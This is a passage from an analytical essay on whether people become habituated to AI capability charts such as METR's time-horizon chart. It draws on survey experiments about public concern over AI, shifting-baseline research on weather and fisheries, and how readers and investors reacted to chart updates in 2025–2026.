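There seems to have been no direct replication since, and one would now be hard to interpret. If a mention of AI is enough to cause the effect, people who see AI news every day may already show it before the study begins. The tree article would then no longer be a neutral comparison, and the two groups might give the same ratings even if nobody had become inured. Researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing new ratings with the original ones. If everyone is already reacting to AI, both groups should rate the distinctive attributes about as highly as the original AI readers did, whereas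 if people have become inured, both groups' ratings should be closer to those of the original tree readers.

The list of traits that people see as distinctively human may also change. Under the usual account of the AI effect, people who come to believe that chatbots have a sense of humor should start to rate humor as less essential to being human. Checking whether they do would test the half of the AI effect that the 2023 studies did not support.

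A later experiment points partly the other way. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about the mind's abilities to act and to feel, before and after showing them what ChatGPT could do. According to a summary by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist, the 133 participants rated their own minds more highly afterwards but considered these abilities, even feeling, less unique to humans. The first change looks defensive, but the second is close to the opposite of moving the goalposts. Some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

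Another experiment bears on Turing's idea that people stop seeing intelligence in a machine once they are told how it works. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people a news story that described a language model either in human terms or as a computation. The wording made no difference to how much of a mind people thought such models had. They rated ChatGPT's ability to think above that of infants and animals but below that of adults. However, a metaphor in a news story explains little, so a full account of how a program works might still have the effect Turing described.

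### Forecasts with a date

People often read a capability chart as a forecast, so it matters whether they react more strongly when the forecast date is near. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), a survey of 2,440 US adults conducted in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups each read that experts expected "transformative AI" in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060) and that it could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The earliest date was at most 33 months away. A fourth group read no forecast.

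Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would disappear, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies. Nearer dates did not generally make them more worried, and did not increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the worry was about the next decade, which is odd because the forecast put the danger 36 years away.

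Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent upheaval, but they did not test this. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. With about 610 people in each group, the survey would miss a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations about one time in five, and smaller differences more often. One forecast could therefore easily reach significance while two equally effective ones did not. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, worry was significantly higher than in the control group, but views on policy were still no different.

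If the credibility explanation is right, a steep chart could fail to alarm people the first time they see it, because they don't believe the forecast it implies. Habituation would not be the cause. Seeing such charts repeatedly might even increase alarm, since a forecast that keeps coming true should become easier to believe.

### Headlines about catastrophe

News about AI disasters makes people rate a disaster as slightly more plausible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.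 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale. That rise was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

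The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some of its critics have argued. The results showed no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

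This is some evidence against the idea that one worry about AI displaces another. But survey respondents answer questions about each worry in turn, whereas a newspaper reader may have time for only one story.

Studies without a control group have found larger shifts. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that wants to raise awareness of such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants one article or video each. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that their average estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles. In a related study, *AI X-risk in the News*, an item from *The Economist* raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a 0–10 scale.

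These participants answered the same questions just before and just after the warning, so many could probably guess how their answers were expected to change. Georgiadis did not investigate how long the effect lasted. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects tended to persist.

### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

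Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

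The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Heard or read before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before. The drop among experts comes from only two people.

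Habituation would explain why the arguments had less effect on people who knew them well, but so would rational updating. Estimates from before the talk offer some evidence against habituation. People who had heard a great deal started out about as worried as people who had heard a little, so earlier exposure does not seem to have reduced their concern. However, anyone who had become bored with the subject would probably not have attended. The audience was also unusually worried, with 93% already agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

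The study also had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. People may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. Nobody surveyed them again, so the higher estimates could have faded within a week.

### From concern to action

People who become more concerned do not necessarily act on it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some first read a fictitious political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

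The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Menon and Zhang found no such effect on policy views, perhaps because their forecasts described only a threat, while these statements also included promises of policies to deal with it.

The researchers then gave participants a chance to sign a petition on Change.org. People who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three percentage points less willing to sign one. Across the whole survey, almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Asking people only what they would do could therefore greatly overestimate how many will act.

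People's reactions also depend on the subject of a warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper lists exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a doubling quantity grows, as one of the obstacles. A logarithmic chart might worsen this bias by showing exponential growth as a straight line. But METR's chart measures AI ability in hours of human work, so a campaigner could easily present it as a warning about jobs.

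### Using AI instead of reading about it

Most people now learn what AI can do partly by using it, and this can make them less alarmed. In *Rage Against the Machine* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They asked 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The rest did the same tasks without it.

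The ChatGPT users were no more afraid of losing their jobs to technology than the other group. They were also 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. The researchers had expected them to become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

Using ChatGPT increased people's support for government-funded training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit themselves but worried about other workers. The researchers had not registered this explanation in advance, and it still needs a separate test.

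The averages also combine different results for women and men. Among women, the share who thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. Among men, the share was 8% without it and 10% with it.

Using a helpful tool for less than half an hour thus reduced some kinds of concern. If the same thing happens outside experiments, concern about AI could fall as more people use it, even if nobody habituates to charts or news. But the ChatGPT of 2023 helped with short tasks while the person stayed in charge. Someone who watches an AI system finish a day's work on its own might become more worried about their job.

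### Charts and repeated exposure

People in all of these experiments encountered the news, argument or tool on a single occasion, so the results cannot show whether a tenth article would affect them less than the first. ScienceBlog reports that Menon and Zhang suggested surveying the same people several times to track changes in their attitudes.

There also seems to be no published experiment in which researchers showed people a capability chart, either once or repeatedly. Articles and forecasts are imperfect substitutes. A chart shows past progress and its direction, which might make it more credible than a bare prediction. It could also leave many viewers unmoved, because they would have to work out what a longer time horizon means for them.

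Researchers could test for habituation by randomly assigning some people to see an updated AI capability chart every month for a year and others to see only the last one. Just before and just after the last chart, they would ask everyone how worried they were. If people habituate, worry should rise less among the monthly viewers. Those viewers could still be more worried overall if the earlier charts had convinced them there was reason to worry, so the researchers would need to compare the level of worry as well as the rise.

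The number of participants would be manageable. Suppose the last chart raises worry by 0.28 points on a five-point scale among people who have not seen one before, about as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that a year of monthly charts halves this effect, and that individual changes in worry have a standard deviation of one point. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% cutoff, each group would need

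n = 2 × (2.8 × 1 / 0.14)² = 800 people

Here 0.14 is the difference between the two rises, and 2.8 is the multiplier for that cutoff and chance of detection.

A third group could read a description of the trend shortly before seeing the last chart. Its members would know what to expect without having seen a chart every month, which would help separate habituation from having nothing new to learn. Keeping people in the study for a year would be harder than recruiting them, and uneven dropout could distort the result, as in the app-store experiment.

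## Field data on how quickly unusual weather becomes normal

The experiments on AI news each lasted a single session, and the longest experiment on computer warnings lasted three weeks. Researchers can compare responses to weather over years, because unusual temperatures recur every year in some places but not in others. Americans on Twitter stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after they had recurred for a few years, but the temperatures still worsened their mood.

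### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the underlying problem in 1995. He argued that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and so has a lower baseline. A century of decline can therefore go unnoticed, even though each generation saw part of it. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome, and his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

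Sarah Papworth, Janna Rist and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2009 and tested the idea in a Yorkshire village. According to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), they asked 50 residents which three birds were most common in the village at the time and which three had been most common 20 years earlier. Young and old did equally well on the present, but older people were more accurate about the past and about whether house sparrows, starlings and wood pigeons had increased or declined.

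The researchers distinguished two ways a baseline can shift. In generational amnesia, older people know how things used to be but younger people never learn it. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw themselves and assume things have always been as they are now. Only personal amnesia could make someone who has watched AI improve since 2019 forget how much it has changed. Generational amnesia could affect people who first try a chatbot in 2026, because they may take its abilities as the starting point.

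Evidence that generations differ has grown since then. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or lengths of experience. On 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people perceived more change or remembered a better environment. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of 31). In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

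The review counted results without weighting them by size or quality, and about 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers. Older people may also remember declines that never happened, although most of the studies covered places that had deteriorated. More fundamentally, every study questioned people of different ages at one point in time, and none followed the same people over the years, so the review provides little evidence about personal amnesia.

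### Two billion tweets

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied change over a few years instead of a generation. They collected 2.18 billion location-tagged tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week to measure how remarkable people found the temperature.

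Next, they calculated each week's temperature anomaly, which is how far the temperature was from the county's average for that time of year in 1981–1990. People tweeted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, as in a very warm March.

The main test relied on differences in recent temperature trends between counties. For example, two counties might both be 3 °C colder in the first week of February than they were in the 1980s, but the cold is new in the first county, while the second has been just as cold that week for the past five years. If people compared the weather with the 1980s, they should comment on it equally in both counties. If they compared it with recent years, they should comment less in the second.

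Moore and colleagues found the second pattern, in which unusual cold stopped drawing extra comment after about five years of repetition. Their estimates implied that people judge the weather mainly against conditions two to eight years earlier. In *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, Frances Moore told Popular Science that the decline in comment was complete by eight years.

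The tweets cover less than three years, so they can't show the same users losing interest over five years. The result comes from comparing places with different weather histories, which could also differ in other ways. Still, this comes much closer to testing personal amnesia than asking older and younger people about birds does.

### The moving-baseline formula

A moving baseline is a weighted sum of past anomalies. If aₜ is the anomaly in year t, people treat as normal

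bₜ = w₁aₜ₋₁ + w₂aₜ₋₂ + … + w₈aₜ₋₈

and what they notice is the difference, aₜ − bₜ. The weights w₁ to w₈ add up to 1 and express how much each earlier year counts.

To see how this works, give each of the years from two to eight back an equal weight of one-seventh and ignore last year. (The real weights are not equal, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) Suppose that a county's Marches suddenly become 2 °C warmer and stay that way:

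| Years since the change | Anomaly (°C) | Baseline (°C) | Difference people notice (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Now suppose the county warms by 0.04 °C every year instead. The baseline lags by five years on average, so the difference people notice settles at 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 °C. After 75 years the county is 3 °C warmer, and the difference people notice is still 0.2 °C.

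Moore and colleagues did the same kind of calculation with their estimated weights and climate model projections. Projected temperatures rose a great deal over the century, but the anomalies people would notice stayed small and were never clearly distinguishable from zero.

Natural variation makes such a small difference even harder to notice. If yearly temperatures in the example typically vary by 0.5 °C around the trend, about one year in three will be colder than the moving baseline. People in that county would regularly have years that felt cold, even though the climate was steadily warming.

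*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) uses a computer model to explore how this could affect politics. In the model, people's opinions on climate policy respond to the weather and to other people's opinions. When people compared the weather with a fixed early baseline, they perceived so much change that everyone came to favor climate policy. When they compared it with the past eight years, opponents who gave extra weight to cold spells took each one as proof that they had been right, and opposition persisted.

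The model assumes that people's baselines shift, so it is not further evidence that they do. When the researchers fitted it to opinion data from nine countries for 2013–2020, they found that opinion could have moved slowly because baselines shifted, because people mixed mostly with others who agreed with them, or because people were hard to persuade. Climate policy was delayed by decades in only about 5% of 100,000 simulated futures, so forgetting past weather need not prevent action.

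### People stopped remarking on the weather but still minded it

People might stop tweeting about a cold winter for two reasons. They may have adapted, for example by insulating their homes, so that the cold no longer bothers them. Or they may be as uncomfortable as before but no longer think it worth mentioning.

To find out which, Moore and colleagues took tweets that weren't about the weather and used software to estimate their mood from the positive and negative words in them. Very hot and very cold temperatures made these tweets more negative, and Popular Science reports that they still did after five to ten years of such anomalies. "Extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it," Moore said in UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*.

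The researchers called this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it cooks. Real frogs don't do this. The Twitter users evidently felt the heat, whereas the frog in the story supposedly never does.

Later work mostly agrees that mood does not adapt. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change*, using 8.2 billion tweets from 190 countries, found that the harm heatwaves do to mood had grown over eight years. In 2022, heatwaves lowered the share of positive tweets by a record 0.53 percentage points. If people had been adapting, the harm should have shrunk, unless heatwaves were worsening fast enough to offset the adaptation. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* also reports that suicides and emergency department visits show no adaptation to rising temperatures.

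A second Lancet Countdown result is weaker support than it appears. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) put the effect of extreme heat on mood in 2023 at 53% above the average for 2006–2022. The researchers estimated how people respond to heat and then applied that response to each year's temperatures, so the rise reflects more heat and cannot show whether people had become more or less sensitive to it.

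All these effects on mood are small. In *The association of climate-induced stressors on risk of negative sentiment*, which covers 462 million European tweets, the risk of a negative tweet was only 0.36% higher when temperatures exceeded about 27 °C. With effects this small, researchers could easily miss partial adaptation. The data are good evidence that people still mind extreme temperatures, but weaker evidence that they mind them just as much as before.

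Someone who is irritable in a heatwave may not be worried about the climate, so the tweets don't show what happens to concern about it or to support for laws.

### Limits and later challenges

Tweets about the weather don't reliably show what people believe about the climate. People may say less about a warm winter because they have come to accept that the climate is changing and see nothing left to discuss. They may also stop tweeting about a third warm winter because local stations have stopped reporting it. Twitter users are also not typical of the population.

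The study also covered only average temperatures. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers caution that future heat could cross biological limits that people have never faced, and that other kinds of extreme weather may be different. For example, a flood that destroys a house would probably still seem remarkable even if there had been another two years earlier.

No study seems to have directly replicated the two-to-eight-year baseline in another country or period. *Social Sensing of Heatwaves* offers some indirect support. Of the three countries it compared, Britain had milder heat than the United States or Australia but produced the most tweets, perhaps because the heat was further from what Britons were used to. But with only three countries, differences in Twitter's popularity could explain the result just as well.

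Some evidence suggests that unusual weather doesn't become normal so quickly. People in 89 countries were more likely to say that their area had warmed if average temperatures there had risen. That would have been hard if they remembered only the last few years and had no other information. But they may have learned about the trend from the news or older relatives, and a person can answer a survey question correctly without thinking the weather is worth tweeting about.

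Records are one way people can learn about a longer past. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, combined a survey of 1,605 American adults with local temperature data going back to 1949. They counted the days in 2022 that were the hottest on record for their date. A person can't feel whether a hot day is a record, so any effect beyond the heat itself probably came from news or conversation.

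Each record day made people slightly more likely to say that excessive heat was worse than in earlier years. The average person had about seven such days, which together moved their answer by about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. A comparison with the distant past can evidently make people notice more, but here it did so only slightly, and record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

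### From temperature to AI

Warming is easy to miss against a moving baseline because it is slow compared with natural variation. In the example above, the difference people noticed was 0.2 °C, less than half the usual variation between years of 0.5 °C.

AI ability has grown far too fast for this. The same formula applies to METR's time horizon if the anomalies are expressed as logarithms. At a doubling time of seven months, a baseline five years behind is 8.6 doublings, or a factor of about 380, out of date. In March 2025, someone with such a baseline would have compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon with one of about nine seconds. Even the 12-month lag in the three-audience model left a more than threefold gap.

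For a lagging baseline to hide AI progress as well as it hides warming, it would have to be less than three months behind at the seven-month doubling pace, and about six weeks behind at the faster pace of 2026. This assumes that individual models typically land within a factor of two of the trend, so that the noise is one doubling.

The first week of February comes only once a year, so in the weather data five years also means five repetitions, and Moore and colleagues could not separate the effect of time from the effect of repetition. If repetition matters more, a person who reads about a new AI model every month could get used to the news in less than half a year. But at the faster pace, AI's time horizon would more than double in that time, so the next model would still be well above that person's baseline.

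The weather study also can't show whether people learn to expect a rising trend. The people it studied got used to a level that kept recurring, such as a run of equally cold Februaries. Warming within their two-to-eight-year memory is so slight that they could hardly have learned its slope from experience, whereas the slope is the most obvious feature of a capability chart.

Charts may even counteract a shifting baseline. When the environment can't recover soon, Soga and Gaston see accurate information about past conditions as virtually the only way to correct people's sense of what is normal. They caution, however, that its effects are often limited and short-lived. A capability chart provides this kind of information by showing the models of 2019 next to today's.

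## How readers have responded to AI capability charts since 2025

METR's chart has been public for less than two years, and its 2026 updates seem to have drawn more notice than those of 2025. If readers had simply got used to the rising line, the later updates should have drawn less. But the record consists of news articles, blog posts and investors' essays by people who chose to write about the chart, so it omits anyone who had seen several versions and ignored the next. There is also no comparison group of similar readers who followed AI without seeing the chart.

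### From a new graph to an obsession

From the start, some readers exaggerated what METR's chart showed. In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts treated a result about software as if it covered tasks in general, which METR had not claimed.

By early 2026, general news outlets were covering the chart. Coast FM wrote in February that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be waiting for the chart's next update. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article by Kevin Roose, called the chart an "obsession" among AI researchers, investors and industry watchers. Roose visited METR's office in April and left uneasy, thinking things would soon get very weird if the measurements were even close to correct.

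METR's researchers, who see the chart more than anyone, had not relaxed either. Roose asked them how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI models build ever better models, would start in 2026. Their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. METR's president, Chris Painter, said it was the first year when it felt as if AI research might be fully automated by the year's end.

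This growing interest is evidence against the idea that alarm has simply faded. But the capability trend also steepened over the same period, and new readers may have replaced those who lost interest.

Journalists also began to warn against misreading the chart. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and a METR employee, Sydney Von Arx, told the magazine that people were reading too much into it. The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes the remark, concluded that AI would probably be more chaotic than skeptics believe but matter less to the economy than most enthusiasts predict. Readers who calm down after an explanation like this have learned something rather than become habituated.

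### Points on the trend and points above it

If surprise drives alarm, results above the trend should get a stronger reaction than results on it. The trend values below start from an earlier model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first row, Claude Opus 4.5 in the others) and assume a doubling every seven months:

| Result | Time horizon | Value on the trend | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 1 hour 40 minutes | Roose's article doesn't mention it |
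| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | A little over 6 hours | Coast FM described a mood that went "from feverish to panicked" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 7.5 hours | Marcus described panic on Twitter |

The reactions fit the prediction. However, journalists look for departures from a trend, so the lack of coverage of GPT-5's result may reflect what editors consider news more than how readers felt.

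Mythos is also a less clear case than the table implies. People panicked, but a reader who had learned the faster pace of 2026 would have expected roughly what METR found. METR tested the model one to two months after the release of Opus 4.6, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's twelve hours would have grown to between 15 and 18 by then.

One reason may be that the chart had reached its limit. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. People may be alarmed that nobody can measure a model properly, even if its estimated ability is on the trend.

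Readers also had reasons to fear Mythos apart from the chart. Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that three weeks of analysis with the latest models, including Mythos, matched a year of manual testing for weaknesses. A frightened post about the chart could have been partly a response to this news.

### Marcus's reply to the panic

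A couple of days after METR published the Mythos result in May, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* told readers to take a deep breath. Marcus accepted that Mythos was very good at coding compared with earlier models, but argued that it had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He also cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos close to the trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

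Marcus also objected to extending the trend line. A baby that doubles its weight in its first four months won't keep doubling it until college, and AI progress could likewise slow if energy or chips run short. He suspected that much of the recent progress came from giving models tools such as code interpreters, which help most in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

None of this looks like the AI effect, in which people invent a new standard after a machine meets the old one. Marcus had already raised the limitation to software a year earlier. He also made a testable prediction, guessing that Mythos would complete under 20% of the work in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on online jobs. He left room to change his mind, writing that there was no need "(yet?)" to panic.

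### Two METR reports in one month

METR issued two publications about two weeks apart in November 2026, which allows a closer comparison. In the first, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called an AI-driven speedup of this size "very unexpected".

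They study AI trends for a living at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, but they were evidently still startled enough to rush out a new forecast within days. They estimated when a company would rather rely on AIs alone to do its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown.

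The second publication, the updated time-horizon chart of November 20, broadly continued the trend and drew calmer press coverage. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reported that the main question was how far progress on tasks that software can check carries over to other work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended ones.

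If surprise matters, we would expect this contrast, but the two reports also differed in content. The first concerned real research at a leading company, which is more worrying than a test score, while the second included reassuring results about judgment. The chart also competed with other news for attention. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, to the same day.

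### From a warning to an expected pace

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. His prediction that this would continue became known as Moore's law. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* applies the name to METR's trend.

A published doubling time can give readers the wrong idea of how fast AI is improving. In March 2026, AI Digest still said that the length of coding tasks AI could do was doubling every seven months. But it also said that ChatGPT could do 30-second coding tasks in 2022 and that the latest agents could do tasks of over fourteen hours. That is almost eleven doublings in a little over three years, or one about every three and a half months. Anyone who expected a doubling every seven months would have been surprised by what agents could do in 2026.

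Moore's law influenced the chip industry as well as describing it. The essay that credited METR's chart with bringing in venture funding was posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 by someone who had made one of METR's test tasks. It explains that chip companies came to accept Moore's rate as the pace they had to match or fall behind, so they all invested enough to match it, and the prediction came true. Its main argument is that the time-horizon chart is likewise both predicting AI progress and causing it, even if no company trains its models on METR's tasks.

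One commenter objected that METR published the chart in March 2025, so it could not have affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. This rules out the chart as a cause of the original trend. The trend also seems to have started steepening before anyone had seen the chart, because the forum post *METR Time Horizons* dates the slower pace to before 2024. But neither point settles whether the chart has affected the models released since.

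The commenter also argued that progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to its size, training data and computing power, and that these laws don't depend on anyone's will. This argument is less convincing because scaling laws only describe what a given amount of computing power achieves. Investors decide how much to buy, and a chart could influence them.

In another online discussion, a METR researcher, speaking personally, gave reasons to doubt that the chart was driving a race. The researcher argued that if it were, AI companies would be asking METR how to make their models more independent, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and company plans would set targets such as 16 hours by a certain date. An employee at an AI company replied in the same discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks. Roose, however, reported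 that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's scores. Both the METR researcher and the employee had an interest in the answer, and there is no public record of how the chart has affected companies' decisions.

### What investors see in it

Investors have used the chart as a reason for optimism. Sequoia's *2026*, an essay the venture capital firm published in January, described the performance of AI agents as the "one exponential curve to bet on" and told founders to "saddle up". It used METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

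Someone warning about AI could have made the same extrapolation. Sequoia started from agents that could work reliably for about 30 minutes, so an eight-hour day was four doublings, or 28 months, away. At the faster pace of 2026, they would take a little over 14 months. The earlier date means that founders will have a product ready sooner, but people whose jobs the agent might do will have less time to prepare.

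Sequoia defined artificial general intelligence as the ability to figure things out and declared that it had already arrived. This was the opposite of the AI effect, since Sequoia gave a machine's achievement more importance, perhaps because the firm makes money by investing in such machines.

If the chart comes to mean something else to people, they may look at it more than ever, whereas habituation would make them look at it less. A big surprise may then make them more enthusiastic instead of alarming them again. Investors who have bet on a rising line should be most alarmed by a point that falls below it, though such a point would reassure someone who is afraid of AI.

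METR meant the chart partly as a warning. Its researcher said in the online discussion that AI companies already believed that AI might soon improve itself, and that METR wanted the public to know this too. The LessWrong essay replies that the information is currently more useful to companies and investors than to the public. Its author concedes that such evidence seems to inform governments, but is unsure whether they draw good conclusions from it.

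People also seem to find support for what they already think in the chart, which Roose called a Rorschach test. Optimists concluded that machines would soon do most of what a skilled person can, worriers expected catastrophe, and some executives changed their business strategy. Skeptics preferred another METR study, in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster but were actually 19% slower. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated that the tools now made developers about 20% faster.

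### Technical reasons to discount the chart

Some readers may be less alarmed because they doubt the measurements. Transformer criticized METR for using contrived software tasks and for timing a small, unrepresentative group of its staff's peers. On this view, METR's chart became popular because it made a widely accepted story look rigorous.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures from inside AI companies. He estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate from models' scores on Epoch AI's index. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the method gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's horizon was about 12 minutes.

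Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from another index, though, and METR never measured it. Naam also considers whether the index is a poor basis for the conversion, whether some of the companies' tasks were impossible, and whether Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead. Even so, an office worker who sees AI fail at ordinary assignments has good reason to take a 16-hour time horizon less seriously.

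The 50% threshold gives people another reason to discount the charts. If success fell off with task length for Mythos as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about four hours at 80%, 50 minutes at 95% and ten minutes at 99%. METR (2026) explained in a January note that it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If flawed tasks kept every model's score below 99%, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

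How much the threshold should reassure people depends on what they fear. A company that wants to replace an accountant needs work that is nearly always right, so it should care about the 99% horizon. A criminal who wants to break into a network can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Five attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time if they were independent, but attempts by the same model are not. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

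Other corrections make the chart more alarming. METR based its human times on successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. By the time the chart came out in March 2025, the models had also passed the stretch that Fithian found easy, which covers tasks that take people up to about 30 minutes. The doublings since then have therefore been harder to achieve than some of the earlier ones.

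A test can also stop showing progress because models have nearly mastered it. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A chart of those scores would be almost flat for two years in which AI improved enormously. Models were also getting close to mastering METR's tasks until METR added longer ones.

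The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, refers to the difficulty of measurement. Some of the new results can't be plotted on a line. For example, METR rated the best models' ability to design evaluations "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish. Readers can take this difficulty as a reason to ignore the chart or as a sign that AI is improving faster than people can test it, as Marcus and Wildeford did in May.

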